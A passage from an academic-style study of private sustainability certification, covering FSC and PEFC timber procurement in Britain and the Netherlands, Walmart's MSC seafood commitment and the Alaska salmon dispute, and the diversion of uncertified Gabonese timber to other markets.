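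Evidence for the logic of appropriateness would have to come from cases where the two motives lead to different choices, such as when owners keep their certificates after their customers stop asking for them. The 2007 paper contains no such test, and Bernstein and Cashore said they were building a theory, not testing one. Their most persuasive example is the change in campaigners' views on plantations, because it is harder to see what the campaigners stood to gain.

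### How much depends on states

A different objection concerned the "non-state" label. In Tim Bartley's account, governments played a large part in FSC's origins, and the Austrian government helped to pay for it. Governments stayed involved afterwards, for example as the owners of most of Britain's certified forest.

Cashore and his colleagues replied that FSC does not get its right to make rules from any government and does not answer to one. When the Forestry Commission certified its forests, it acted as a landowner, and other owners remained free to refuse. The group had never claimed that states were unimportant, and it accepted that public agencies had helped to pay for some schemes. Bernstein later went further, calling the non-state scheme an ideal type and saying that few real schemes are completely independent of states.

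This defends the definition but concedes much of Bartley's point, since a scheme can have private authority and still owe its growth to public money or public land. Law also affects what private schemes can do, because world trade rules mainly restrict governments. Bernstein and Cashore cite Bartley's account of a proposal that the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, certify whole countries for their working conditions. The agency rejected this after developing countries objected that it would be a trade barrier. Private bodies avoided that problem by certifying individual factories.

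Dingwerth (2017), in *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative*, suggested that a private scheme's relationship with states also affects how it justifies itself. FSC and other early schemes worked where governments had failed to act, and they stressed their democratic features, such as open meetings and votes for every interest. Later schemes often entered areas that governments already regulated. In those areas, according to Dingwerth, people still expect states to set the goals, and private standard-setters mostly present themselves as helping to meet those goals. He also found that newcomers had less need to justify themselves, because by then people were used to private regulation.

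If he is right, certification as a general practice came to be taken for granted, although no single scheme won the authority Cashore had in mind. But this acceptance did not bring in the rest of the market. In 2012 the ISEAL Alliance, an association of sustainability schemes, called its annual conference "Beyond the 10 Percent", after the share of world markets that many of its members saw as their ceiling.

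## Governments as timber buyers, 2000 to 2015

In July 2000 the British government promised that its departments would buy only legal timber and would favour sustainable timber. It used contracts to do this and passed no law. According to Defra, the environment department, the government required legal timber in every contract to supply central government and invited bidders to offer sustainable timber as an option. Departments preferred bids that offered sustainable timber but did not insist on it.

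A furniture maker that can't show its wood is legal may lose a ministry's order for desks, but it commits no offence and can still sell them to a bank. Governments can also require more of their own suppliers than they usually require of everyone. The EU Timber Regulation, which has applied in full since 2013, binds everyone who places timber on the EU market but requires only that the wood be legal. By then, British government contracts required it to be sustainable too. In *Promoting Legal and Sustainable Timber*, Brack (2014) counted 26 countries with some purchasing policy of this kind.

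Trade law also restricts governments less as buyers than as regulators. The 1947 agreement at the core of world trade rules left out government purchasing. A later agreement covers it, but by July 2014 only the EU, its member states and 14 other countries had joined, and Canada and the United States were the only major timber exporters among those 14. Austria faced threats of a trade challenge when it tried to restrict imports. Nobody challenged Norway's complete ban on tropical timber in public buildings, though Brack thought it probably broke the purchasing rules.

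### What counted as proof in Britain

The promise had little effect at first. In 2002, TTJ reported, a parliamentary committee found no evidence, "systematic or even anecdotal", that departments had changed what they bought. A House of Commons motion, *Illegal Timber* (UK Parliament, 2002), complained that the refurbished Cabinet Office contained wood from Cameroon, which had no recognised certification scheme. After Greenpeace campaigned over this wood and Indonesian plywood at the Home Office, the government set up the Central Point of Expertise on Timber (CPET) to advise its buyers.

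Those buyers were not foresters, so a certificate was the simplest evidence they could ask for. The government hired two consultancies, ProForest and ERM, to write criteria for acceptable certificates and assess the schemes against them. The consultancies took advice from WWF, the Timber Trade Federation and the five schemes they were about to assess, according to TTJ's *Expert advice*.

Each criterion earned a scheme 0 points if the scheme dealt with it inadequately, 1 if partially and 2 if acceptably. To count as proof of sustainability, a scheme needed at least 1 point on every relevant criterion and at least 75% of the available points. If there were 20 relevant criteria, worth up to 40 points, a scheme that scored 2 on ten of them and 1 on the other ten would pass with 30, but a scheme with 38 points and a single zero would fail.

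| Scheme | November 2004 | August 2005 | 2006 review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FSC | Sustainable | Sustainable | Sustainable |
| Canadian Standards Association | Sustainable | Sustainable | Sustainable |
| SFI | Legal only | Sustainable | Sustainable |
| PEFC | Legal only | Sustainable, on probation | Sustainable |
| Malaysian scheme (MTCC) | Legal only | Legal only | Legal only |

Products also had to contain at least 70% sustainable wood. SFI's forests passed, but its label did not show how much of a product came from them. PEFC failed because it involved too few interested groups in writing its standards and its certification process lacked consultation and public information.

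In April 2009 the government tightened its own rule, so that legal timber was no longer enough. Departments had to buy wood from sources independently verified as legal and sustainable, recycled wood, or wood with an export licence under an EU agreement against illegal logging. In rare cases, such as timber for sea defences, they could still buy wood that was only legal. In April 2010 the government added social criteria, such as labour standards.

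### The Dutch committee

The Netherlands asked for legal and, where possible, sustainable timber from 2004, and only for sustainable timber from 2010. Central government was to buy 100% sustainable timber by 2010, and local and regional governments by 2015. *Dutch Procurement Criteria for Timber* (2014) covers forest management, chain of custody and how a certification scheme is run. A separate part sets out how an umbrella body such as PEFC must judge the national schemes it endorses.

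The Dutch Timber Procurement Assessment Committee (TPAC) assesses certification schemes and advises a minister, who decides. In November 2008 it accepted FSC in all countries but only PEFC's German and Finnish national schemes, according to Preferred by Nature's *Dutch procurement* (2008). TTJ reported that TPAC later accepted PEFC as a whole, giving it top marks on 15 principles and a partial score on three. TTJ also reported that it rejected a complaint about the decision from five campaign groups.

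TPAC excluded PEFC's Malaysian member from that approval. The conversion of forest to other uses, the rights of indigenous peoples and the availability of maps remained in dispute. The government accepted the scheme temporarily, pending a review due in 2016. The ministry did not endorse a final finding that the scheme complied until November 2025, according to Wood Central's *Netherlands Upholds Malaysia's PEFC Standard After Major Review* (2025). In Britain, CPET stopped assessing national schemes one by one from 2009 and relied on PEFC's endorsement instead.

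### Why a ministry could not simply ask for FSC

B&Q could tell its suppliers that it wanted only FSC wood, but a ministry in the EU generally could not. EU rules required it to describe the timber it wanted and to consider any supplier who could show that a product fitted the description. A tender could ask for wood from forests whose managers protect biodiversity and name FSC as one way to prove it, as long as it also allowed other proof. The same rules apply to European public bodies that buy AI.

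In the leading case, the European Commission took the Dutch government to court because a tender for coffee machines by the province of North Holland had referred to the EKO organic label and the Max Havelaar fair trade label. In May 2012 the European Court of Justice ruled that a public buyer may set environmental and social criteria but may not define them simply as conformity with a label. A 2014 directive let buyers name a label as proof, subject to conditions, as long as they accepted equivalent evidence.

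For years British officials left social criteria out of their definition of sustainability because they believed that the law forbade them. They were more cautious than they needed to be, since Brack points out that other EU countries included such criteria without challenge. The omission made no practical difference, because departments bought FSC and PEFC wood, and both schemes covered social issues.

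Few suppliers used their right to offer evidence other than certification. CPET estimated in 2010 that buyers found fully certified products in 60–70% of cases. Nearly all the rest came from certified forests through a supplier that had no chain-of-custody certificate. Only 2–5% came from uncertified forests, mostly tropical hardwood for uses such as harbour defences. Some local buyers still wanted a particular label. In a 2013 survey, 60% of Dutch local authorities said they aimed to buy FSC products.

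### How the criteria helped PEFC catch up

After the November 2004 result, PEFC and SFI had six months before departments would begin to treat the schemes differently. Both changed their rules and asked for a new assessment in April 2005, and the government accepted both in August. PEFC promised more openness and wider participation, and SFI introduced a way to track the percentage of certified wood in a product. Sam Bond, writing for the news site edie, quoted the environment minister as saying the changes "have yet to be tested in practice".

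Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace attacked the decision at once. In a statement that the policy institute IATP republished, they objected that PEFC let companies log ancient forests unsustainably and that most of its national schemes had not yet adopted the standard CPET had just approved. The second complaint was fair, and the government responded by keeping PEFC on probation until 2006. The assessment could not settle the first, because the assessors read each scheme's documents and talked to its staff but did not check any forests.

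Some in the timber trade thought the criteria favoured FSC. A critique in TTJ noted that FSC had issued certificates in 61 countries but had approved national standards in only nine. Elsewhere, its auditors adapted a generic standard after a quick local consultation. The critique argued that if PEFC failed for lack of participation, FSC should have failed too. The charge of inconsistency seems right, although CPET did mark FSC down on some points, and FSC later changed its interim standards.

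Public contracts in Britain now accepted either FSC or PEFC certificates, so they gave a mill no reason to hold both. The government's test had made PEFC give outsiders more say, but PEFC gained nothing under it by going further. Belgium tried to keep some reward for doing so. When its experts could not agree on all the national PEFC schemes, it accepted every one but told buyers to prefer FSC, the Belgian PEFC scheme and the other PEFC schemes that the experts had approved unanimously.

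### Construction: LEED and the London Olympics

Builders use most of the timber that governments pay for. Construction accounted for about four-fifths of the £416 million a year that British departments spent on timber products between 2012 and 2016, according to figures in *Buying Right* (Brack, 2018).

In the United States, the LEED building rating system, run by the private non-profit U.S. Green Building Council, created demand for certified wood in construction. For years, LEED gave a project one point if at least half of its new wood, by cost, was FSC-certified. Federal agencies and many cities required LEED ratings for their own buildings, so FSC's label influenced public contracts even though no government had named it.

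SFI and its supporters campaigned to open the credit, arguing that it shut out most of North America's certified forest. Environmental groups replied that SFI's standard was too weak to deserve a point. In 2010 the council's members voted on replacing FSC with benchmarks open to any scheme, but the proposal fell short of the required two-thirds majority. In 2016 the council opened another route that recognised SFI and PEFC wood. The dispute was fiercer than the credit's direct effect justified, since the 2009 version of LEED offered 110 points and a project could reach any rating without this one.

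The organisers of the London 2012 Olympics bought 12,500 cubic metres of timber, all from sustainable sources, and the Olympic Park received both FSC and PEFC certification. Most ministries reported worse results. A single project with a deadline, a public target and one site is much easier to check than thousands of contracts for doors and paper.

### Who checked the deliveries

In October 2006, six years after the promise, Greenpeace was still finding illegal plywood at the Houses of Parliament and at Admiralty Arch, a nearby government building, according to IEMA's *Illegal timber at Parliament* (2006). A 2010 study for CPET estimated that 50–60% of relevant contracts contained the timber requirement and that departments checked only 10% of deliveries. It called the estimate "very subjective" because departments kept so little data.

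Reporting improved after 2011, but overall compliance was still unclear. For 2012–13, seven of 21 departments said that all their paper met the government's buying standards, and five said that less than half did. Only 11 reported any spending on construction, and five of those had no data on compliance. The Ministries of Defence and Justice together bought over 80% of all timber products, so gaps in their construction records mattered more than a small ministry's paper purchases. The departments reported these figures themselves, and the figures excluded contracts below about €134,000.

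Dutch evaluators found a similar gap in 2011. The contracts they sampled generally specified sustainable wood, but often the contractor had not supplied it or nobody could prove that the contractor had. In Denmark, where the policy was still voluntary, a 2013 evaluation found that up to 75–80% of furniture and paper contracts complied, but compliance was much lower in construction. The Danish government used that finding when it made the policy compulsory.

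The British rule also left out the health service, schools, universities and local councils, which may account for as much as 80% of public purchasing. When WWF and ProForest wrote to 433 councils in 2011–12, only about 70 reported any timber policy. In 2016 the government closed CPET and stopped requiring departments to report on timber. Brack wrote his 2018 study for WWF, which had pressed for the policy, but his account of weak monitoring agrees with the government's documents.

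### What happened to certified wood's share

Certified wood gained ground quickly in both countries. The figures, which Brack collected from trade and research bodies, cover timber and panels.

| Certified share of market | 2005 | 2008 | 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 55% | over 80% | no figure |
| Netherlands | 13% | 34% | 68% |

The British figures cover home-grown wood as well as imports, and much of the home-grown wood already had certificates by 2002. But slides from about 2007 on the British policy, published by The Forests Dialogue, give 55% for imports, so one of the two sources may have mislabelled the same number.

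It is hard to credit the British rule with most of the rise, because the certified share passed 80% in 2008, a year before departments had to buy sustainable timber. Suppliers knew the change was coming and may have prepared for it. But the 2007 slides described public demand for certified timber as "still low" and gave the flexible policy as the suspected cause. Large retailers had been asking for certificates since the 1990s, and PEFC had certified a great deal of European forest. The evidence that government buying raised the share is stronger for the Netherlands, where the share doubled between 2008 and 2011, while TPAC was approving schemes and the government was making sustainable timber compulsory.

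Public buyers can also affect wood they never buy. A merchant who must supply certified plywood for a prison contract may find it simpler to stock only certified plywood and sell it to everyone. B&Q sought chain-of-custody certificates for key stores partly to win public customers. One estimate that Brack cites is that governments directly buy 10–12% of a typical market and influence up to 25% once such effects are included. A draft of *The impact of timber procurement policies* (Martin and Ghazali, 2015) estimated that central government policy affected 20–40% of sales in Britain, directly or indirectly. Some of the affected wood might have been certified anyway, so these figures are upper limits on what the policies achieved.

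No study has separated the policy's effect from that of the other pressures, and Brack thinks it can't be done. A 2010 study of the British policy called it "one of the drivers", along with campaigners and companies' own wish to manage risk. In Belgium, one study found that the government's policy had little impact, but the certified share still rose from 15% in 2008 to over 40% in 2012, after several federations had agreed in 2011 to increase it.

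### Buying, judging and the source of authority

Government purchases of certified timber products fit Cashore's definition of non-state governance, since no one has to sell to a government. But the British and Dutch governments also wrote their own definition of sustainable forestry and assessed private certification schemes against it. When PEFC's procedures fell short, it rewrote them in order to pass, and the new rules applied to all its members, whether or not they sold to a government. PEFC's authority therefore did not come from the market alone.

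In *Dynamic governance interactions* (2014), Gulbrandsen concluded that states had responded differently to certification in forestry and in fisheries, but that their responses had strengthened the private scheme in both sectors. The British and Dutch policies fit this conclusion, because official approval gave FSC and PEFC customers and a public endorsement that neither could have given itself.

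The governments needed the schemes just as much, because they had no inspectors in foreign forests. When they left buyers to judge uncertified wood themselves, suppliers hardly ever offered any. Denmark wrote its own detailed criteria in 2007 but dropped them in 2010 because it decided that asking for FSC, PEFC or an equivalent was simpler and had much the same effect. In 2014 it reintroduced detailed criteria, modelled closely on Britain's, and accepted FSC and PEFC certificates as proof.

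## Concentrated retailers and their suppliers, 1994 to 2014

A supermarket, unlike a European ministry, can insist on one particular certificate. Whether its fish suppliers get that certificate depends largely on how much they need the supermarket's orders. Researchers who study global supply chains explain private standards mainly through this bargaining power, whereas Cashore asked whether producers accept the rules as legitimate.

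### Buyer-driven chains

The sociologist Gary Gereffi distinguished two kinds of supply chain in *The Organization of Buyer-Driven Global Commodity Chains*, a 1994 chapter about how American retailers shaped factories overseas. In a producer-driven chain, such as car making, a manufacturer with costly plants and technology controls its parts suppliers and dealers. In a buyer-driven chain, such as clothing or toys, a retailer or brand designs and sells the goods, and independent factories compete to make them. This lead firm can set terms for the factories without owning them because it controls design, marketing and access to shoppers, which are harder to copy than a sewing line.

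Retail is concentrated when a few chains make most of the sales. This strengthens the lead firm because suppliers have fewer other ways to reach shoppers. By January 2014 Walmart had 25% of American food sales, according to the seafood trade analyst Sackton (2014). But that figure doesn't show how much any one supplier depends on Walmart, because a fish processor may sell most of its fish abroad or to restaurants.

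Gereffi, John Humphrey and Timothy Sturgeon extended the theory in *The Governance of Global Value Chains* (2005) to explain why some buyers supervise their suppliers closely while others simply place orders. Their explanation uses three variables. Complexity is how much information the two firms must exchange about the product. Codifiability is how fully they can write that information down so that the supplier can act on it without long discussions. Capability is whether the supplier can do the work without help. The table lists the five types of chain that different combinations produce, in order of increasing buyer control.

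| Type | Complexity | Codifiability | Capability | What the buyer does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market | Low | High | High | Buys a standard product at the going price |
| Modular | High | High | High | Sends a detailed specification, which the supplier meets with its own equipment |
| Relational | High | Low | High | Works out the product with a supplier it has come to trust |
| Captive | High | High | Low | Instructs and supervises a small supplier that can't easily leave |
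| Hierarchy | High | Low | Low | Makes the product itself |

"Fish from a well-managed fishery" is a complex requirement because it depends on how many fish are left, what else the nets catch and whether anyone enforces the rules. Without a standard, a retailer would have to discuss all this with each supplier, as B&Q did at first. A standard puts the details in writing, so the retailer only has to ask for a certificate, and its staff don't need to understand fishing. In effect, certification turns a relational chain into a modular one. In *Testimony of Jeffrey Rice* (2013), Walmart's senior director of sustainability told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's people were "certainly not experts on fisheries management".

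Writing down a requirement doesn't give a supplier the skill or money to meet it. If few suppliers can meet it, the retailer has to help them or go without, which is roughly what Home Depot found with certified lumber. A certificate also weakens the retailer's hold on a supplier in one respect, because a fishery can show the same certificate to every supermarket. A factory that has bought machines to make one chain's own-brand goods may have no other use for them.

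### One supplier's calculation

A hypothetical fish processor has sales of $20 million a year, and its largest customer now demands certified fish. Audits, fees and staff time would cost $150,000 a year, plus a royalty of 0.5% on the labelled fish it sells to that customer. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), the main certification scheme for wild fish, charges that royalty rate, according to SeafoodSource (2012). The other figures are invented. If the processor refuses, it has to sell that fish elsewhere, and lower prices and extra selling effort cost it some percentage of those redirected sales.

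| Retailer's share of sales | Cost of certifying | Loss if replacing the retailer costs 1% | Loss at 5% | Loss at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $160,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 40% | $190,000 | $80,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |

The processor certifies if losing the retailer would cost more than certification. If replacing the retailer costs 5%, the processor certifies once the retailer takes more than about 17% of its sales. If replacing the retailer costs 1%, the processor never certifies, even if the retailer buys everything, because other customers will take the fish at nearly the same price.

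If one processor in forty refuses certification, a retailer can give its orders to the other thirty-nine. But if processors that handle most of the catch refuse together, the retailer may have to change its policy or leave shelves empty.

### Walmart's promise

In 2004 Peter Seligmann, head of the environmental group Conservation International, brought Walmart's chief executive, Lee Scott, a pound of salmon from a Walmart store. It was 15% cheaper than anywhere else, dyed pink, and came from Chilean farms that Seligmann said were ruining the coast. The teaching case *Walmart's Sustainability Journey* (Hyatt, 2012) tells the story largely through Peter Redmond, the vice president who ran Walmart's seafood business. Scott told Redmond that protecting fish was right, and also that "the color of money is always going to be green".

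Redmond's first project was farmed shrimp, of which Walmart sold 80 million pounds. Walmart chose Best Aquaculture Practices (BAP), a standard from an industry association, but had Conservation International review it first. The association said the review led it to make protection for wetlands clearer and to be more open about how it wrote the rules. A group campaigning for mangrove forests still objected that the industry had designed the scheme for its own benefit. Walmart also brought suppliers and campaigners together in a seafood network. A Greenpeace representative told Redmond they had always expected to go to Walmart's head office to hang a protest banner.

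For wild fish, Walmart chose MSC, which WWF and the food company Unilever had created in the late 1990s on the model of FSC. In January 2006 Walmart promised to buy all its wild-caught fresh and frozen fish for North America from fisheries that met MSC's standard. A spokeswoman told Gallagher (2006), in *Wal-Mart Sets 100% Sustainable Fish Goal*, that the company would do so "within the next three to five years". Walmart's British chain, ASDA, made the same promise.

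Redmond's main worry was running out of fish. *Wal-Mart's Sustainability Strategy (C)* (Denend and Plambeck, 2010) reports that Walmart was buying about $750 million of seafood a year in 2007 and that this business was growing by roughly 25% annually. He also had to avoid raising prices, and his buyers were judged on sales rather than on fish stocks. According to Hyatt's case, the MSC promise also meant that as more retailers insisted on the label, MSC would come under pressure to certify enough fish to supply them.

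### How fisheries responded

By the mid-2010s MSC had certified hundreds of fisheries, and thousands of products carried its label. In July 2013 a Walmart spokesperson told Fishermen's News (2013) that roughly 69% of the wild fish the company sold in the United States came from fisheries that were certified or still under assessment. Walmart had promised to reach 100% by 2011.

Walmart had already loosened the policy in 2011, when it began to accept certificates "equivalent" to MSC's and fish from fishery improvement projects as well. It did not name an equivalent, and World Fishing reported that no exact one existed.

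Producers gained less as the label spread. Alaska Public Media's *Many Alaska Salmon Packers Pull Out of MSC Certification Program* (2012) observed that the label had once been rare and valuable but became less so as more fisheries obtained it. The two plywood mills in the earlier example had the same problem. Fishing companies also complained that retailers kept whatever premium shoppers paid.

In *The rise of territorial eco-certifications*, Foley and Havice (2016) studied fishing industries that responded to the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) by building their own certification schemes in Japan, Iceland and Alaska, with others under discussion in Canada and the United States. The industries objected to MSC's costs and to what they saw as its monopoly over access to big retailers. They also disliked having an outside body judge fisheries managed by their own governments, often using data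 those governments had paid to collect.

In 1998, when MSC was new, Norway asked FAO on behalf of the Nordic countries to look into common guidelines for fish labels. In 2005 FAO published guidelines under which schemes should have outside assessment, scientific evidence and a way to complain. Any national industry could then build a scheme on them and claim that it met a United Nations standard.

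### Alaska leaves MSC

Auditors had certified Alaska's salmon in 2000 and again in 2007. The state's fisheries department applied for the certificate at first, then pulled out, and an industry foundation took over in February 2010. On 17 January 2012 the foundation announced that eight processors, which handled about three-quarters of the salmon harvest, were withdrawing their support. The certificate would lapse on 29 October.

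Cost was the reason most often given. A spokesman for Alaska's pollock fleet, which had its own MSC certificate, said that reassessment was expensive and slow. The foundation told Supermarket News that most of the processors wanted to put their money "toward a broader marketing message". Sustainable Brands' *Walmart Considers Cutting Alaskan Salmon Processors After 40 Drop MSC Label* reported that the processors also complained that MSC's label eroded their own brand. In a joint letter, 27 companies said that many of their customers had asked for an alternative to MSC, according to Perishable News' *Alaska Salmon Processors Clarify MSC Salmon Position*.

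The alternative was Responsible Fisheries Management (RFM), a certification scheme from the Alaska Seafood Marketing Institute. The institute is a public corporation that promotes the state's fish, and the governor appoints its board from the industry. RFM followed the FAO guidelines and used outside auditors, but environmental groups had no part in running it at first.

Anyone developing a rival certificate risked retailers rejecting it. Suppose the processor in the example sells 20% of its fish to the retailer, and replacing that customer would cost 5% of those sales. MSC certification would then cost it $170,000 a year, and refusing to certify would cost $200,000. If a rival certificate costs $80,000, it is cheaper on average than MSC certification when the retailer is more than 55% likely to accept it. The "or equivalent" clause presumably made acceptance seem likely enough.

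### Refusal and reversal

In June 2013 Walmart told its salmon suppliers in writing that they must have Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) certification or be working towards it. Alaskan companies took this to mean that Walmart would stop buying their salmon. The Environmental Law Institute, a research group in Washington, congratulated Walmart and agreed that Responsible Fisheries Management (RFM) certification was not consistent with MSC certification (*Major Retailer Lauded for Demanding Credible Fishery Certification*, July 2013). Alaskan fishermen protested with placards such as "Don't let outsiders tell us what to eat".

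Senator Mark Begich of Alaska also took up the case, lobbying Walmart. A Senate subcommittee called Rice to testify on 24 September. By then the federal government's purchasing agency had revised its guidelines to stop excluding Alaskan salmon, and the catering company Sodexo had also changed its policy. Rice promised the senators that Walmart would keep selling Alaskan fish. He said it had asked The Sustainability Consortium, a group of companies, universities and campaigners, to write principles for judging certification schemes.

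The consortium had to decide what "equivalent" meant. Both MSC and the Alaskan institute took part, according to The Sustainability Consortium's *Case Studies*. Environmental groups wanted to help interpret the principles as well as write them, and at one point threatened to leave. The final principles were general and left their interpretation to each company.

On 24 January 2014 Walmart announced that RFM met the principles and that it would buy Alaskan fish without an MSC certificate. Sackton called this the first independent evaluation of a seafood label. That overstates its independence, because Walmart belonged to the consortium and itself applied the principles to RFM.

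### Why Walmart gave way

The Alaskans did not depend heavily on Walmart. Rice said Walmart had bought well over 50 million pounds of fresh and frozen Alaskan seafood in two years, or somewhat more than 11,000 tonnes a year. MSC's certificate covered 287,000 tonnes of Alaskan salmon in 2011. Even if processing removes half of a fish's weight, and everything Walmart bought was salmon, it took about 8% of the processed weight. The true share could be higher because the estimate leaves out canned salmon. In the processor's table, a customer that small can impose its demands only if it is expensive to replace.

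It is less clear whether Walmart could have replaced the original eight Alaskan companies. A group led by a boat owners' association, with seven processors as members, kept Alaska's MSC certificate going, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Alaska salmon fishery earns MSC re-certification*. Up to a quarter of the harvest, about 70,000 tonnes, came from companies outside the original eight, several times what Walmart bought. But other retailers also wanted MSC fish, and the smaller processors may not have been able to pack what Walmart needed.

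Sackton credited the importance of Alaskan seafood, since a policy that excluded some of the world's best-managed salmon looked wrong. The fishermen's campaign credited the hearings, protests and meetings. Both probably mattered. Walmart's customers knew the Alaskans' product by name, and Walmart also sold to many Alaskans who worked in the industry. A supplier of plain plywood has neither that reputation nor a senator who will call its customer to a hearing. The case shows that suppliers with scarce goods can push back, but political support also helped, so it is unclear whether scarcity alone would have been enough.

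Walmart also won concessions from the Alaskan institute, which announced changes to RFM in the spring of 2014. The institute's chairman, Kevin Adams, explained that "we made promises to them" about sustainability, governance and structure (Perishable News' *ASMI Plans Seafood Certification Changes, Task Force Created*). A large buyer had made a rival scheme tighten its rules, as the British government had done with PEFC.

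The retreat from the 2006 promise continued. Walmart Canada's policy now aims for certified or improving fisheries by 2025, subject to "price, availability, quality, customer demand" and local regulation, as quoted in the *Walmart summary report* by SeaChoice, a Canadian campaign group. SeaChoice found that none of the products sold in 2023 met the commitment.

### Conditions for private rules to work

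Gereffi and the political scientist Frederick Mayer thought that private rules would flourish only in limited circumstances. Mayer and Gereffi (2010), in *Regulation and Economic Globalization*, proposed four conditions:

1. The chain must have a suitable structure. The lead firm needs leverage over its suppliers, as B&Q had over furniture makers, or a few companies must control a narrow point in the chain, as traders do with Amazon soy.
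2. Demand for the firm's products must depend on its brand. Home Depot had a name to protect, and the mills that sold it lumber mostly did not.
3. Consumers, workers or other activists must be able to act together to put pressure on companies.
4. The lead firm's commercial interests must fit the social or environmental goal.

Walmart met the second condition easily and the fourth for a while, because it wanted fish to sell in ten years' time. It stopped meeting the fourth when the MSC rule threatened its supply of Alaskan salmon. It met the first condition less fully than its size suggested. The third worked against the standard, since the fishermen who organised protests wanted Walmart to accept less than MSC certification. Activists can push a retailer towards or away from a standard, so it matters which side has more or better-connected activists.

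Mayer and Gereffi also expected production to concentrate in the largest developing countries, and some forms of public regulation to grow stronger there. They expected private rules to survive, but as part of broader institutions that involve governments and other groups.

### Standards as a tool of the brands

Peter Dauvergne and Jane Lister, of the University of British Columbia, took a more critical view in *Eco-Business* (2013). They argued that big brands adopt sustainability programmes because these help them learn where their materials come from, gain more control over suppliers, cut waste and protect their reputations. The environmental gains are real but limited, because the savings help the companies sell more.

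Walmart's early motives fit this well. Redmond wanted a steady supply at no higher cost for a business growing by a quarter each year, and the fisheries paid for the audits. Scott said he hoped his granddaughter would still be able to eat salmon, and he may have been sincere, but that doesn't explain why Walmart chose a method that its suppliers paid for.

The events of 2013 are harder to explain as an attempt to control suppliers. An outside standard gave Walmart information about its suppliers but not control over them, because MSC wrote the rules and the processors could leave. A private code would have given Walmart more control, but it accepted less because an outside standard was more credible than its own claims, which was also why B&Q wanted one.

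### Where power and legitimacy part ways

Bargaining power explains better who gets certified and when, and legitimacy explains better which certificate they end up with.

If power keeps producers in a scheme, they should leave as soon as staying is a greater burden than leaving, however long they have belonged. Under Cashore's three-phase model, long membership should build some loyalty. Alaska's salmon industry joined the MSC almost at its start but left after twelve years, when the burden of staying seemed too great. Evidence from British forest owners also supports the explanation based on power.

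Power alone explains the choice of scheme less well. A retailer that cared only about price and supply could have accepted RFM in June 2013 and avoided a Senate hearing. Walmart first refused, then waited for principles that outsiders had helped to write, and asked the Alaskans to improve their governance. It worried about whether critics would believe the certificate. The case does not rule out that this was another commercial calculation, about reputation. But that calculation makes sense only if other people's judgements of whether a scheme is fair and credible carry weight, which is Cashore's point.

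The Alaskans' motives were also mixed. They complained about cost, and a cheaper MSC certificate might have kept some of them in the program. But they also objected that campaigners could change the standard whenever they liked, and that Alaska's constitution had required sustainable fishing long before MSC existed. Those objections were about authority, and a lower price would not have resolved them. Irving had similarly mixed motives in its dispute with FSC in the Maritimes.

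Some firms seem to have been less troubled by whether to leave MSC. 10th & M Seafoods signed the processors' joint letter about leaving and is also listed among the seven companies that joined the group keeping the MSC certificate.

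## Uncertified timber and palm oil sold to other markets, 2005 to 2026

Alaska's salmon processors could refuse Walmart's terms partly because they had other customers. A logging company or oil palm plantation with other customers can likewise go on producing as before and sell to buyers with weaker requirements, which is called diversion. Home Depot counted its reduced purchases of Indonesian lauan as progress, but if other importers bought the same plywood, the loggers had no reason to change their practices.

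### When a rule only rearranges trade

Suppose producers make 100 units of a good, 35 of which already meet a standard. A group of buyers that takes 30 units, and used to buy from all the producers, announces that it will accept only compliant goods. The group now buys from the producers of the 35, and other customers take the goods it gave up. Every producer sells as much as before. The group can truthfully report that all its purchases comply, although no producer has changed its practices.

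If buyers who require certification take 60 units, the 35 units already certified aren't enough. Producers of at least 25 more units must get certified, or those buyers will go short. The other 40 units can stay uncertified, because their buyers still don't require certification.

How many producers change depends on what it costs them. Assume that the cheapest of the 65 non-compliant units costs $1 to bring up to standard, the next $2, and so on up to $65. Compliant goods must then sell at a premium that covers the cost of upgrading the last unit needed. The table assumes that buyers pay this premium on every compliant unit they buy.

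| Demanding buyers take | Units that must change | Premium per unit | Total premium paid | Cost of the changes | Paid to producers who already complied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 60 | 25 | $25 | $1,500 | $325 | $875 |
| 90 | 55 | $55 | $4,950 | $1,540 | $1,925 |

In the middle row, more than half of the money goes to producers who already complied. The price difference could also be a discount on non-compliant goods, which is roughly what British forest owners saw. If the buyers won't pay more than $15, only 15 units change, and the buyers find only 50 of the 60 compliant units they wanted.

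Transport costs limit diversion. If goods from distant compliant producers cost $4 more per unit to ship, buyers would rather pay a nearby producer an extra $3 per unit to comply. A few producers may therefore start complying even when enough compliant goods already exist.

Diversion leaves the land unaffected by a rule, whereas displacement moves the damage from one place to another. In displacement, a plantation might obey a new rule and stop clearing forest, and another company might then clear forest elsewhere to supply the oil that the first no longer produces. Trade records can reveal diversion, but displacement shows up only on land outside the scheme, so it is hard to tell whether agreements such as the Amazon soy pact have caused it.

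### Gabon's logs

Forest covers about 85% of Gabon, in central Africa, and in 2008 the country was the world's third-largest exporter of tropical logs. France, the former colonial power, was its main customer until Chinese buyers arrived in large numbers in the mid-1990s. *What Happens When the Market Shifts to China?* (Kaplinsky, Terheggen and Tijaja, 2010) uses trade data and Terheggen's interviews in Gabon to compare what the two groups of buyers wanted.

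| | European buyers | Chinese buyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of legal logging | Important | Not required |
| Sustainability certificate | Important, usually FSC | Not required |
| Quality | High | Medium |
| Volume | Small | Large |
| Price | Critical | Critical |

Between 1990 and 2007, China's share of the world's tropical log imports rose from 14% to 68%, and India's from 5% to 17%. The share of rich OECD countries fell from 78% to 11%. By 2007, a Gabonese logger who thought FSC certification too expensive could sell to a very large market whose buyers didn't ask for it.

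The figures overstate the loss of demand for certified wood. Most of the OECD's lost share had belonged to Japan and South Korea, which took 56% of the logs in 1990 and less than 5% in 2007. The five largest European importers had only about 12% to begin with. European buyers were also switching from logs to sawn wood and plywood, which the log figures leave out. China bought more than three times the volume of Gabonese timber that France did, but paid about the same in total.

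It is also doubtful that loggers turned to China to escape certification. Chinese demand grew because the country was building houses and exporting furniture while its government restricted logging at home. Chinese mills particularly liked okoumé, the tree that dominates Gabon's forests. Loggers would probably have sold much more to China even if European buyers had asked for nothing. In Kaplinsky and his colleagues' other case, Thai cassava, the market also moved for unrelated reasons. Thailand's exports of cassava pellets to Europe fell from about nine million tonnes in 1989 to 250,000 in 2005, mainly because European farm reforms made local grain cheaper.

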